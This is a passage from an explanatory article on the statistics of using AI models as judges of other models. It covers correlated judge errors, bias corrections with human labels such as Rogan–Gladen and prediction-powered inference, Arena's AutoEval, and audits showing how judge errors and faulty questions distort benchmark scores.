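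Weighting didn't help much. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, lower than a plain majority vote, and on Kohli's other datasets it closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved. Removing a judge sometimes helped more, with accuracy rising in six of the nine leave-one-out tests, including by 1.3 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was removed. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between plain majority voting and three stricter rules for deciding which verdicts to trust, using 100 human labels per dataset. It chose plain majority voting on all eight new datasets.

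Some of the correlation may come from hard or ambiguous items, which any judge is likely to get wrong. Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people disagreed to account for this, but that explained only 7% of the gap on the main dataset. People's disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for AI models. Even on RewardBench, though, where the right answer is usually clearer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

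### Choosing judges with different errors

Using judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

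Mixing strong and weak judges made a bigger difference. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, even though they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. An evaluator therefore shouldn't choose a panel by its correlation alone, because weak judges can err independently but too often. The average correlation can also be low when a small group of judges shares the same errors, as Hossain and colleagues showed by adding such errors artificially.

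All these figures describe verdicts on individual items. A ranking combines many items, so mistakes that judges share largely cancel out if they affect every candidate equally, but not if they favour one candidate. None of the three papers measured how strongly mistakes that favour one candidate are correlated across judges. The variance estimates in the previous section can't detect these mistakes either, because a preference that every judge shares looks like a real difference between the candidates.

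### Rank intervals that include the judges

Ten judges' verdicts on 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether the preferred responses beat the rejected ones. The result was significant in 79% of samples when every vote was counted separately and in 52% when each pair was counted as one observation. In one sample, 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03 with the first method and 1.52 with the second; the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. In two other categories, maths and following precise instructions, the two methods led to different conclusions in at most 2% of samples.

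Counting each item once corrects that error, but the resulting interval still applies only to the judges on the panel. Kohli says this of the intervals in that paper, which come from resampling items only, and the same is true of Xu, Tan and colleagues' intervals. To include the choice of judges, an evaluator can resample both:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, keeping all the verdicts on an item together.
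2. Draw judges at random with replacement, keeping different prompts or versions of one model together.
3. Refit the ranking, including any γ values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record every candidate's rank.

A candidate's rank interval is the middle 95% of its recorded ranks. In the example with four candidates, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three judges with replacement. Cedar comes first in 16 of them, second in 4 and third in 7, so its interval runs from first to third. With the original three judges kept fixed and unlimited items, the interval would contain only first place.

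The interval is rough because there are only three judges. In 3 of the 27 draws, one judge makes up the whole panel, and resampling three judges understates the variance between them by about a third. Also publishing the leave-one-out rankings would show readers that Cedar's position depends on Judge 3.

Resampling also can't reveal a bias that every judge on the panel shares. To account for one, the evaluator has to change the assumptions and see how far the ranks move. Vossler and colleagues do this with a Bayesian model, in which the evaluator can adjust how much the prior allows a judge's error rates to differ between candidates. They report that their intervals contained the true values more often than those from existing methods, by 30% in some cases. However, the model treats judges' errors as independent once an answer's true mark is known, so its intervals may still be too narrow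 for a panel with correlated errors.

In the four-candidate example, Cedar leads Ash by 0.07 marks, so if the whole panel overrates Cedar's long answers by 0.1 marks, Ash is the better model.

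## Correcting AI judges with human labels

Human labels can reveal a bias that all the AI judges on a panel share, which adding more AI judges can't do. The usual hybrid design corrects an AI judge's total with human labels on a random sample of the answers it has marked. The evaluator doesn't have to know whether the judge favours length, markdown or its own style, because the sample measures the combined effect of these biases. The corrected score estimates what the human labellers would have given, so it depends on who they are.

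### The judge-error equation

Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Let p be the candidate's true accuracy, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and c its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Right answers that the judge accepts make up p × s of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − p) × (1 − c). The observed score is therefore

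q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

If a candidate is right 90% of the time and the judge has s = 0.88 and c = 0.98, then q = 0.792 + 0.002 = 0.794, or 79.4%. The judge accepts only 2% of wrong answers but rejects 12% of right ones, so the candidate scores 10.6 points below its true accuracy.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects an observed 79.4% to 0.774 / 0.86, or 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the same equation works for win rates, where p is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the candidate.

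The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies noise in the observed score. The correction can also give impossible scores. With the judge above, a perfect candidate would score 88% on average, so an observed 90% corrects to 102%.

The evaluator has to estimate s and c from the human sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. If the judge marks N unlabelled answers, and the human sample contains n_1 right answers and n_0 wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

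(q(1 − q)/N + p²s(1 − s)/n_1 + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/n_0) / J².

Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate s and c at all. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled sample and adds the difference to the judge's average on everything else:

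estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + (human average on sample − judge's average on sample).

Suppose people label 300 answers and accept 89% of them, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 300. The judge accepts 79.4% of another 9,700 answers. The corrected estimate of the human acceptance rate is 79.4 + (89 − 78), or 90.4%.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ (lambda) that controls how much the judge counts:

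estimate = human average on sample + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The method uses the λ that minimizes the variance, and this λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human ones closely. Here λ is about 0.46, and the estimate becomes 89.6%.

The table shows how precise each method would be for a candidate whose true accuracy is 90%, using this judge, 300 human labels and 9,700 unlabelled answers.

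| Method | Centre of interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 79.4% | ± 0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 90% | ± 3.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, s and c estimated from the sample | 90% | ± 4.2 |
| PPI | 90% | ± 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 90% | ± 2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, s and c known exactly | 90% | ± 0.9 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest interval, but its estimate is wrong. Rogan–Gladen with estimated error rates does worse than the 300 labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled answers were right. Ordinary PPI also does slightly worse than the labels alone. Only PPI++ does better, by about as much as adding 200 labels would.

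PPI and PPI++ need the labelled answers to be a random sample of the candidate's answers. If people label mostly easy items, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. Rogan–Gladen still works if the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided s and c are the same in both sets, so evaluators may be tempted to reuse one set of labels for many candidates.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

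Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep s and c in the calculation but limit how far they can stray. They estimate a candidate's failure rate, though the method is the same for accuracy:

1. Count the four combinations of human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample.
2. Use the counts to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates.
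3. Find the values of p, s and c that make all the verdicts most probable, with s and c confined to their ranges.

The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

n_11 log(ps) + n_10 log(p(1 − s)) + n_01 log((1 − p)(1 − c)) + n_00 log((1 − p)c) + m_1 log q + m_0 log(1 − q).

In the n terms, the first digit is 1 if the person accepted the answer, and the second is 1 if the judge did. m_1 and m_0 count the unlabelled answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and q is the observed score from the judge-error equation.

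The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so they widen when labels are scarce. If the judge accepted 238 of 270 right answers, s has to lie between about 86% and 90%. If it accepted 24 of 27, the range is about 79% to 93%. The true value will often lie outside a 75% interval, which can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce variance.

In the paper's tests, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Mean squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like having up to about 10% more labels. A second version, which groups answers by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few. The advantage should fade as labels accumulate, because variance shrinks but a bias from badly placed limits might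 not.

The method doesn't automatically give an interval that contains the true value as often as its confidence level implies. An evaluator can include sampling uncertainty by resampling the labelled and unlabelled answers, then recomputing the ranges and refitting each time. But this uses the same labels to set the ranges and to compute the likelihood. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, so it doesn't establish how well such an interval would perform.

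### One correction for several models

Labelling 300 answers for each of 20 candidates takes 6,000 labels. An evaluator could avoid most of that work by measuring s and c once and using the same values to correct every candidate's score. This works if the judge's error rates don't depend on which candidate wrote the answer. They may, because judges can favor certain lengths and styles and accept mistakes they would make themselves.

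Suppose model B is better than model A, but the judge has more trouble recognising B's right answers. Specificity is 0.98 for both.

| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Observed score | Corrected with s = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.95 | 76.4% | 84.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 0.83 | 74.9% | 82.8% |

The shared correction leaves A ahead and widens its lead from 1.5 points to 1.7. When the correction uses the same s and c for both models, the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, a shared correction therefore makes the scores look more trustworthy without changing the order of the models.

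Fiedler derives the error this causes. If s and c are the judge's real rates for a candidate, and s* and c* are the shared ones, the corrected score is off by

(p(s − s*) − (1 − p)(c − c*)) / (s* + c* − 1).

A's estimate is too high by 0.80 × 0.05 / 0.88, or 4.5 points, and B's is 7.2 points too low. The error is larger with a weaker judge because the denominator is smaller.

### Fiedler's results on MMLU-Pro

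Fiedler tested the corrections by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as an evaluator might when a new model has no labels yet. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

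| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval did not contain Gemma's true lead. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma apparently did better on those than on the rest.

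The set-up may explain part of the biology result. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and assessed whether it was accurate and sufficient, while the reference label was based only on whether the final answer was correct. A judge that rejected thin reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the final answer was right. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that something about those answers was responsible. An evaluator could easily create the same mismatch by giving the judge and the human labellers slightly different questions.

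Fiedler recommends publishing J for each candidate, and the difference in J between candidates, before trusting any shared correction. In biology, these figures would have revealed the problem, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In maths, the difference in J was within sampling error, so publishing it would not have shown that the shared correction was wrong to give Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied.

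Uncorrected scores sometimes get the gap between two models right. Fiedler also tested law and engineering, and in each subject one judge's raw scores gave almost exactly the true lead, because the judge misjudged both models by about the same amount. Without human labels, an evaluator can't know when this has happened.

### Dorner and colleagues' factor of two

If every candidate needs its own labels, the judge is only useful to the extent that it reduces how many. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most it can save. Let ρ now be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels for a candidate's answers. Even with unlimited judged answers, n human labels can be worth at most

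n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They prove that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ at this when verdicts are right-or-wrong, people label a random sample, and the method treats the judge as a black box.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This condition applies when evaluating a new model that may be better than any available judge.

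The running example meets this condition, since the judge's verdicts are right 89% of the time and the candidate's answers are right 90% of the time. The judge rejects 20.6% of answers, but more than half of the rejected answers are right, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is bad. The formula gives a factor of 1.69, so 300 labels are worth at most about 506.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed, because the agreement can be due to chance. If a candidate is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of answers at random, the judge's average is exactly correct, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. Confirming that the average is correct would take the evaluator as many labels as measuring the candidate directly.

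For pairwise comparison the condition often fails, because a typical candidate wins only about half its comparisons and a judge can easily agree with people more often than that. The formula still applies. If the candidate wins half the time, there are no ties and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement with people | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth |
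|---|---|
| 66% | 1,114 |
| 75% | 1,333 |
| 85% | 1,961 |
| 90% | 2,778 |
| 95% | 5,263 |

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor from real verdicts on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. It came close to two for some candidates but never reached it, which fits the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the factor was often much lower than two, and with right-or-wrong verdicts it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

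Dorner and colleagues also describe a more drastic failure at the frontier. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge is right on 80. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more. Every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. If every candidate gets right everything the judge does, and more, the ranking is exactly reversed.

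### Ways round the limit

A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, a set of human labels can be worth up to four times as many. A judge can be that much more accurate than even a very strong candidate when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it can be when the judge has a reference solution. Using the judge's probabilities instead of firm verdicts also helps a little. It raised the factor to just above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B on MMLU.

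The limit also applies only to unbiased methods. Constrained maximum likelihood accepts some bias, so the proof doesn't cover it, but the gains Shen and colleagues report are modest. Knowing s and c in advance reduces the number of labels needed much more. In the earlier table, known error rates cut the interval from ± 3.4 points to ± 0.9, which would otherwise take about 13 times as many labels. But the evaluator needs a source for those rates, and using another candidate's rates is what went wrong in Fiedler's biology test.

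Another approach is to choose which comparisons people make. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets the evaluator pick the next pair of candidates based on earlier votes, then gives more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to be picked, so that the choice doesn't distort the scores. Each pair has its own λ, the weight given to the judge. Where the judge adds little, λ is near zero and the result depends almost entirely on human votes. The method produces intervals for ranks as well as scores, which makes it more useful for leaderboards.

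### Sending hard cases to people

Evaluators often accept the AI judge's high-confidence verdicts and have people label only the low-confidence items, such as those where the verdict changes when the answers swap places. This is a sensible way to fix individual verdicts but a poor way to correct a total, because nobody measures the errors among the high-confidence verdicts. Suppose a judge has high confidence in 8,000 verdicts, of which 5% are wrong, and low confidence in 2,000, of which 35% are wrong. If people relabel all 2,000, the 400 high-confidence errors remain. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge that abstains when its confidence is low can also add bias if it abstains more often for some candidates than for others.

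It is better to label a random sample from both the unsure and confident groups and weight each group's error rate by the group's size. With 300 labels, a split proportional to group size would put 60 in the unsure group and 240 in the confident group. The most precise estimate of the overall error rate uses about 106 and 194. That split needs about 13% fewer labels than the proportional one for the same precision, so most of the benefit comes from sampling both groups and not from the exact split.

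Choosing items carefully can also reduce the number of human labels needed to test the judge itself. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's marks correlate with people's when experts can label only a few items. The method first measures how well the judge agrees with other AI models on the whole dataset, which needs no human labels. It then draws 20 random subsets and has experts label the one where that agreement is closest to its level on the whole dataset. Compared with a single random subset, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. The gain depends on the assumption that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. The method was less helpful for deciding whether a judge was good enough to use, beating random selection 65% of the time.

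People can also judge with an AI model's help, by reading its critique or verdict before they decide. This may help them find errors they would have missed, but it is a problem if the evaluator uses their labels to correct the same AI judge. In the running example, suppose people adopt the judge's verdict in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Their labels would put the candidate's accuracy at 86.8% instead of 90%, and every method above would be estimating the wrong number. The evaluator can avoid this by asking people to record their verdicts before they see the AI's.

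### Can an AI judge replace a person?

Some evaluators want to use an AI judge without any correction, on the grounds that it is as good as another human labeller. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a way to check this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It needs several people who have labelled the same items:

1. Set aside one person's labels.
2. On each item, compare how closely that person and the AI judge match the remaining people.
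3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for being cheaper.
4. Repeat for everyone. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the AI matches the other annotators at least as well as one person does on 80% of items, and that person does at least as well as the AI on 85%. With an allowance of 10 points, the AI has to beat 75% instead of 85%, so it wins if there are enough items to rule out chance.

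Passing the test shows that the AI is a reasonable stand-in for one labeller on a typical item. The ranking could still change if the AI replaced human labellers, because its disagreements with them could all favour one model.

An AI judge can agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other and still save little expert work. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI released in 2025, experts compare pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict their preferences. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are rare and win rates are near 50%, adding the grader's verdicts to 1,000 expert verdicts gives only about the precision of 1,114 expert verdicts, however many comparisons the grader makes. The low agreement between experts means that much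 of the difficulty lies in the task, and a grader might look better if it were tested on predicting the average of several experts instead of a single expert's verdict.

### Reward models trained on votes

Human labels can also train a judge instead of correcting its total. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 256 human labels to train a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts a preference from the judge model's internal state instead of its stated verdict. Across six judges and four benchmarks, this worked better than taking the majority of five verdicts or telling the judge to disregard length and position. The probe is suited only to the kind of data it was trained on. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts a judge's confidence to fit human preferences, similarly warns that the adjustment may not help groups missing from the labelled data.

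Arena does this on a far larger scale. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to score new models before people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval has it answer real prompts from the site that already have recorded answers. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and AutoEval turns the difference into a probability that voters would prefer the new one. It then combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way. Once enough people have voted, the human result replaces the estimate.

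To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released afterwards. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Because the reward model was not trained on any votes for those models, this is good evidence that AutoEval can tell strong models from weak ones.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about models with similar scores. Suppose the test covered 40 models and the figure is Spearman's correlation (Arena says only "ranking correlation"). If AutoEval swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the table, it would get all 20 of those pairs wrong, but the correlation would still be 0.996. Reversing the order within every group of four, so that the fourth-best model came first, would give 0.981. When so many models are spread over a wide range, the correlation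 depends mostly on the large differences between them.

Arena's figures for individual pairs are more useful. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. These gaps are small, since a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of comparisons. But if the 90% covers all pairs more than 10 points apart, every mistake must be among pairs 10 to 15 points apart, and accuracy for that group could be well below 90%. The "true" gaps also come from live votes, which contain errors.

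Arena says that live voting, like AutoEval, can't separate models whose scores are within 5 points of each other. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points in November, so an AutoEval score could not have settled which deserved first place.

Like any correction shared across models, AutoEval can also be wrong for an individual model. Its reward model learned from votes on earlier models, and a new model has no labels of its own until people vote on it. If the new model's style is unlike anything in the training data, the reward model could misjudge it while remaining accurate for most others, and a correlation over dozens of models would hardly change. Arena notes that voters' expectations shift and that differences between models become subtler as models improve, so a test on models released after April 2026 can't establish how accurate AutoEval will be for later ones.

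## How judge error can look like a capability plateau

A judge that was accurate for last year's models may be less accurate for this year's, because stronger models solve harder problems and the judge may fail to recognise some of their correct answers. Scores then level off while the models keep improving, and readers may mistake this for a capability plateau.

### Constant error and growing error

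In the judge-error equation from the previous section, q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c), the observed score q depends on the candidate's true accuracy p and the judge's sensitivity s and specificity c.

If s and c are the same for every model, judge error caps the scores and shrinks the gaps between them. With s = 0.88 and c = 0.98, the equation becomes q = 0.02 + 0.86p. A perfect model scores 88%, and readers could mistake the missing 12 points for problems that no model can solve. This cap limits the score itself, while the single-judge ceiling limits reliability. The curve keeps its shape because every gain shrinks by the same factor, so a true gain of 7 points appears as about 6.

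The curve flattens when the judge makes more mistakes on harder problems. In this invented example of four successive models, the judge's specificity stays at 0.98 but its sensitivity falls.

| Model | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Observed score | True gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 | 59.0% | | |
| 2 | 75% | 0.93 | 70.3% | 15 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.87 | 74.3% | 10 | 4.0 |
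| 4 | 92% | 0.82 | 75.6% | 7 | 1.3 |

On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, the true gain of 7 points from model 3 to model 4 would be about five standard errors. The observed gain is less than one standard error, so most readers would conclude that progress had stopped.

Sensitivity falls because it is an average over all of a model's right answers, and a stronger model has more of them on hard problems. Suppose each model solves everything its predecessor did. The judge then accepts 97% of right answers on the problems that model 1 can solve, 77% on those that model 2 adds, 42% on those that model 3 adds and 21% on those that model 4 adds. The observed gain is

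true gain × (share of the new right answers that the judge accepts − share of wrong answers that it accepts).

For model 4, the score rises by 7 × (0.21 − 0.02), or about 1.3 points. If the judge accepted 2% of the new right answers, the same rate as for wrong ones, the score wouldn't rise.

A perfect judge would give these same four scores to models whose true accuracies were 59.0%, 70.3%, 74.3% and 75.6%. Those models really would be levelling off, so the scores alone can't show whether the plateau is real or caused by judge error.

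### The same effect in pairwise comparison

If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a true win rate w appears as 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.6w, so a model that should win 90% of its comparisons appears to win 74%. On the Elo-like scale, its true lead of about 382 points shrinks to about 182.

No model can appear to win more than 80% of the time under this judge, so no measured lead over a single opponent can exceed 241 points. Near that cap, real improvements add little to the measured lead. A model that raises its true win rate from 90% to 97% gains 222 points, but its measured gain is only 40.

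Judge error shrinks small leads proportionally less than large ones. When two models are nearly equal in strength, the judge's reversals shrink the gap between them by about 40%. Scores on a benchmark that compares every new model with one old, weak baseline will therefore flatten sooner than scores on one that compares new models with each other. But the reversal rate may rise when both answers are good and the difference between them is subtle. If it reaches 50%, the verdicts are random and every model appears equally strong.

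### Two judges on Omni-MATH

Omni-MATH is a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems with reference answers. Its developers also trained an AI judge, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a model's final answer matches the reference. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed the problems by hand and released a corrected version, Omni-MATH-2. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that this kind of judge can't mark properly, such as proofs. Five models then answered the other 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini marked the answers.

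The last two columns show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

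Kimi K2 Thinking leads with Omni-Judge as the judge, but Gemini 3 Pro leads with GPT-5 mini. A judge can also hide progress between models. Gemini 3 Pro came out a few months after GPT-5 and is 5.4 points ahead of it with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but the two are level under Omni-Judge.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, the gap between the judges widens steadily as the problems get harder, which would be expected if Omni-Judge's sensitivity were falling. For GPT-5 and Kimi, Omni-Judge is stricter than the other judge on easy problems but more lenient on the hardest.

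Errors in both directions could explain that reversal. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but the numbers they marked correct differ by only about 44. So Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts were all correct, Omni-Judge rejected about 5% of GPT-5's right answers and accepted about 23% of its wrong ones. Errors at those rates would lower scores on easy problems, where most answers are right, and raise them on hard problems, where more are wrong.

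This doesn't explain Gemini's 12-point gap, so Omni-Judge's error rates probably differed between candidates. They may have differed because Omni-Judge's input and output together were limited to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), which a long solution to a hard problem could exceed.

### The audit of the disagreements

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

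The 96.4% applies only to cases where the judges differed, since the audit covered no others. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 270 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 6.5%, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. GPT-5 mini may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5, and an audit of disagreements can't detect those.

The audit also covered no other model's answers. It gives good reason to prefer GPT-5 mini as a judge, but Gemini's first place depends on verdicts about Gemini's answers that the mathematicians didn't check. The five models aren't a series of releases from one developer. The study is therefore strong evidence that a weak judge can change a ranking and hide a gap, but weaker evidence that judge error has flattened a trend over time.

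Faulty problems can cap scores too. Of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside, 61 had originally come with an image. On 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 wrong. In one of the audited disagreements, the reference answer listed four pairs of numbers, although infinitely many satisfy the problem. GPT-5 found them all, but GPT-5 mini rejected its answer for not matching the reference.

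### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit in which physicists examined six benchmarks on which leading models had mostly scored poorly. On four of them, the physicists reviewed the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run and sorted the failures by cause, separating the judge's mistakes from faulty questions.

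| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Judge's error | Faulty question or reference answer | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases, but the main cause of failure varied by benchmark. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use programs with fixed rules to compare answers, and those programs account for 88 of the 95 judging errors. PHYBench's program gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference answer was √6P/18, although the two are equal. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of an expert-written benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, a better judge would have changed little because most failures came from bad questions or reference answers.

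Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and gave different labels to 56 of them (28.6%), which a third person then settled. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the judge and the other blamed the question, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated review of each case, which may have influenced their labels.

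### What dropping questions does to the scores

Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from these four benchmarks and ran the models again with an AI judge. The scores below are GPT-5.6-Sol's averages over four attempts. The fourth column shows the highest the old score could have risen from dropping questions alone, which assumes the model had scored zero on every dropped question.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Old score | Most that dropping could give | Corrected score |
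|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions can explain only a small part of the rise, so most of it must come from better judging. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, dropping questions could explain all of it.

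The reviewers looked for faults only among questions that the model had failed. The preliminary runs covered 502 questions, and nobody checked the 252 that the model had passed. Some of those may also be faulty, and the judge may have accepted some wrong answers. Of the 116 questions left in HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol had already passed 104, so a high score on the set is unsurprising. If 10 of those 104 passes were undeserved, the corrected score could be too high by as much as 9 points. Ansari and colleagues reply that many of the dropped questions had wrong reference answers and that the model had often solved them correctly. That is a fair reason to drop them, but the passes still needed checking.

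Choosing questions by one model's failures can also favour that model. Before the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were level on HLE-Physics at about 47%, but afterwards GPT-5.6-Sol led by 3 points. On PHYBench, judge error had created differences rather than hiding them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points under the old program, but after the correction all three models were within 3 points.

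The other two benchmarks avoid most of this selection problem because experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same AI judge marked the answers before and after these changes, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. That rise is good evidence that faulty questions and reference answers had held the score down, though only one expert checked each question.

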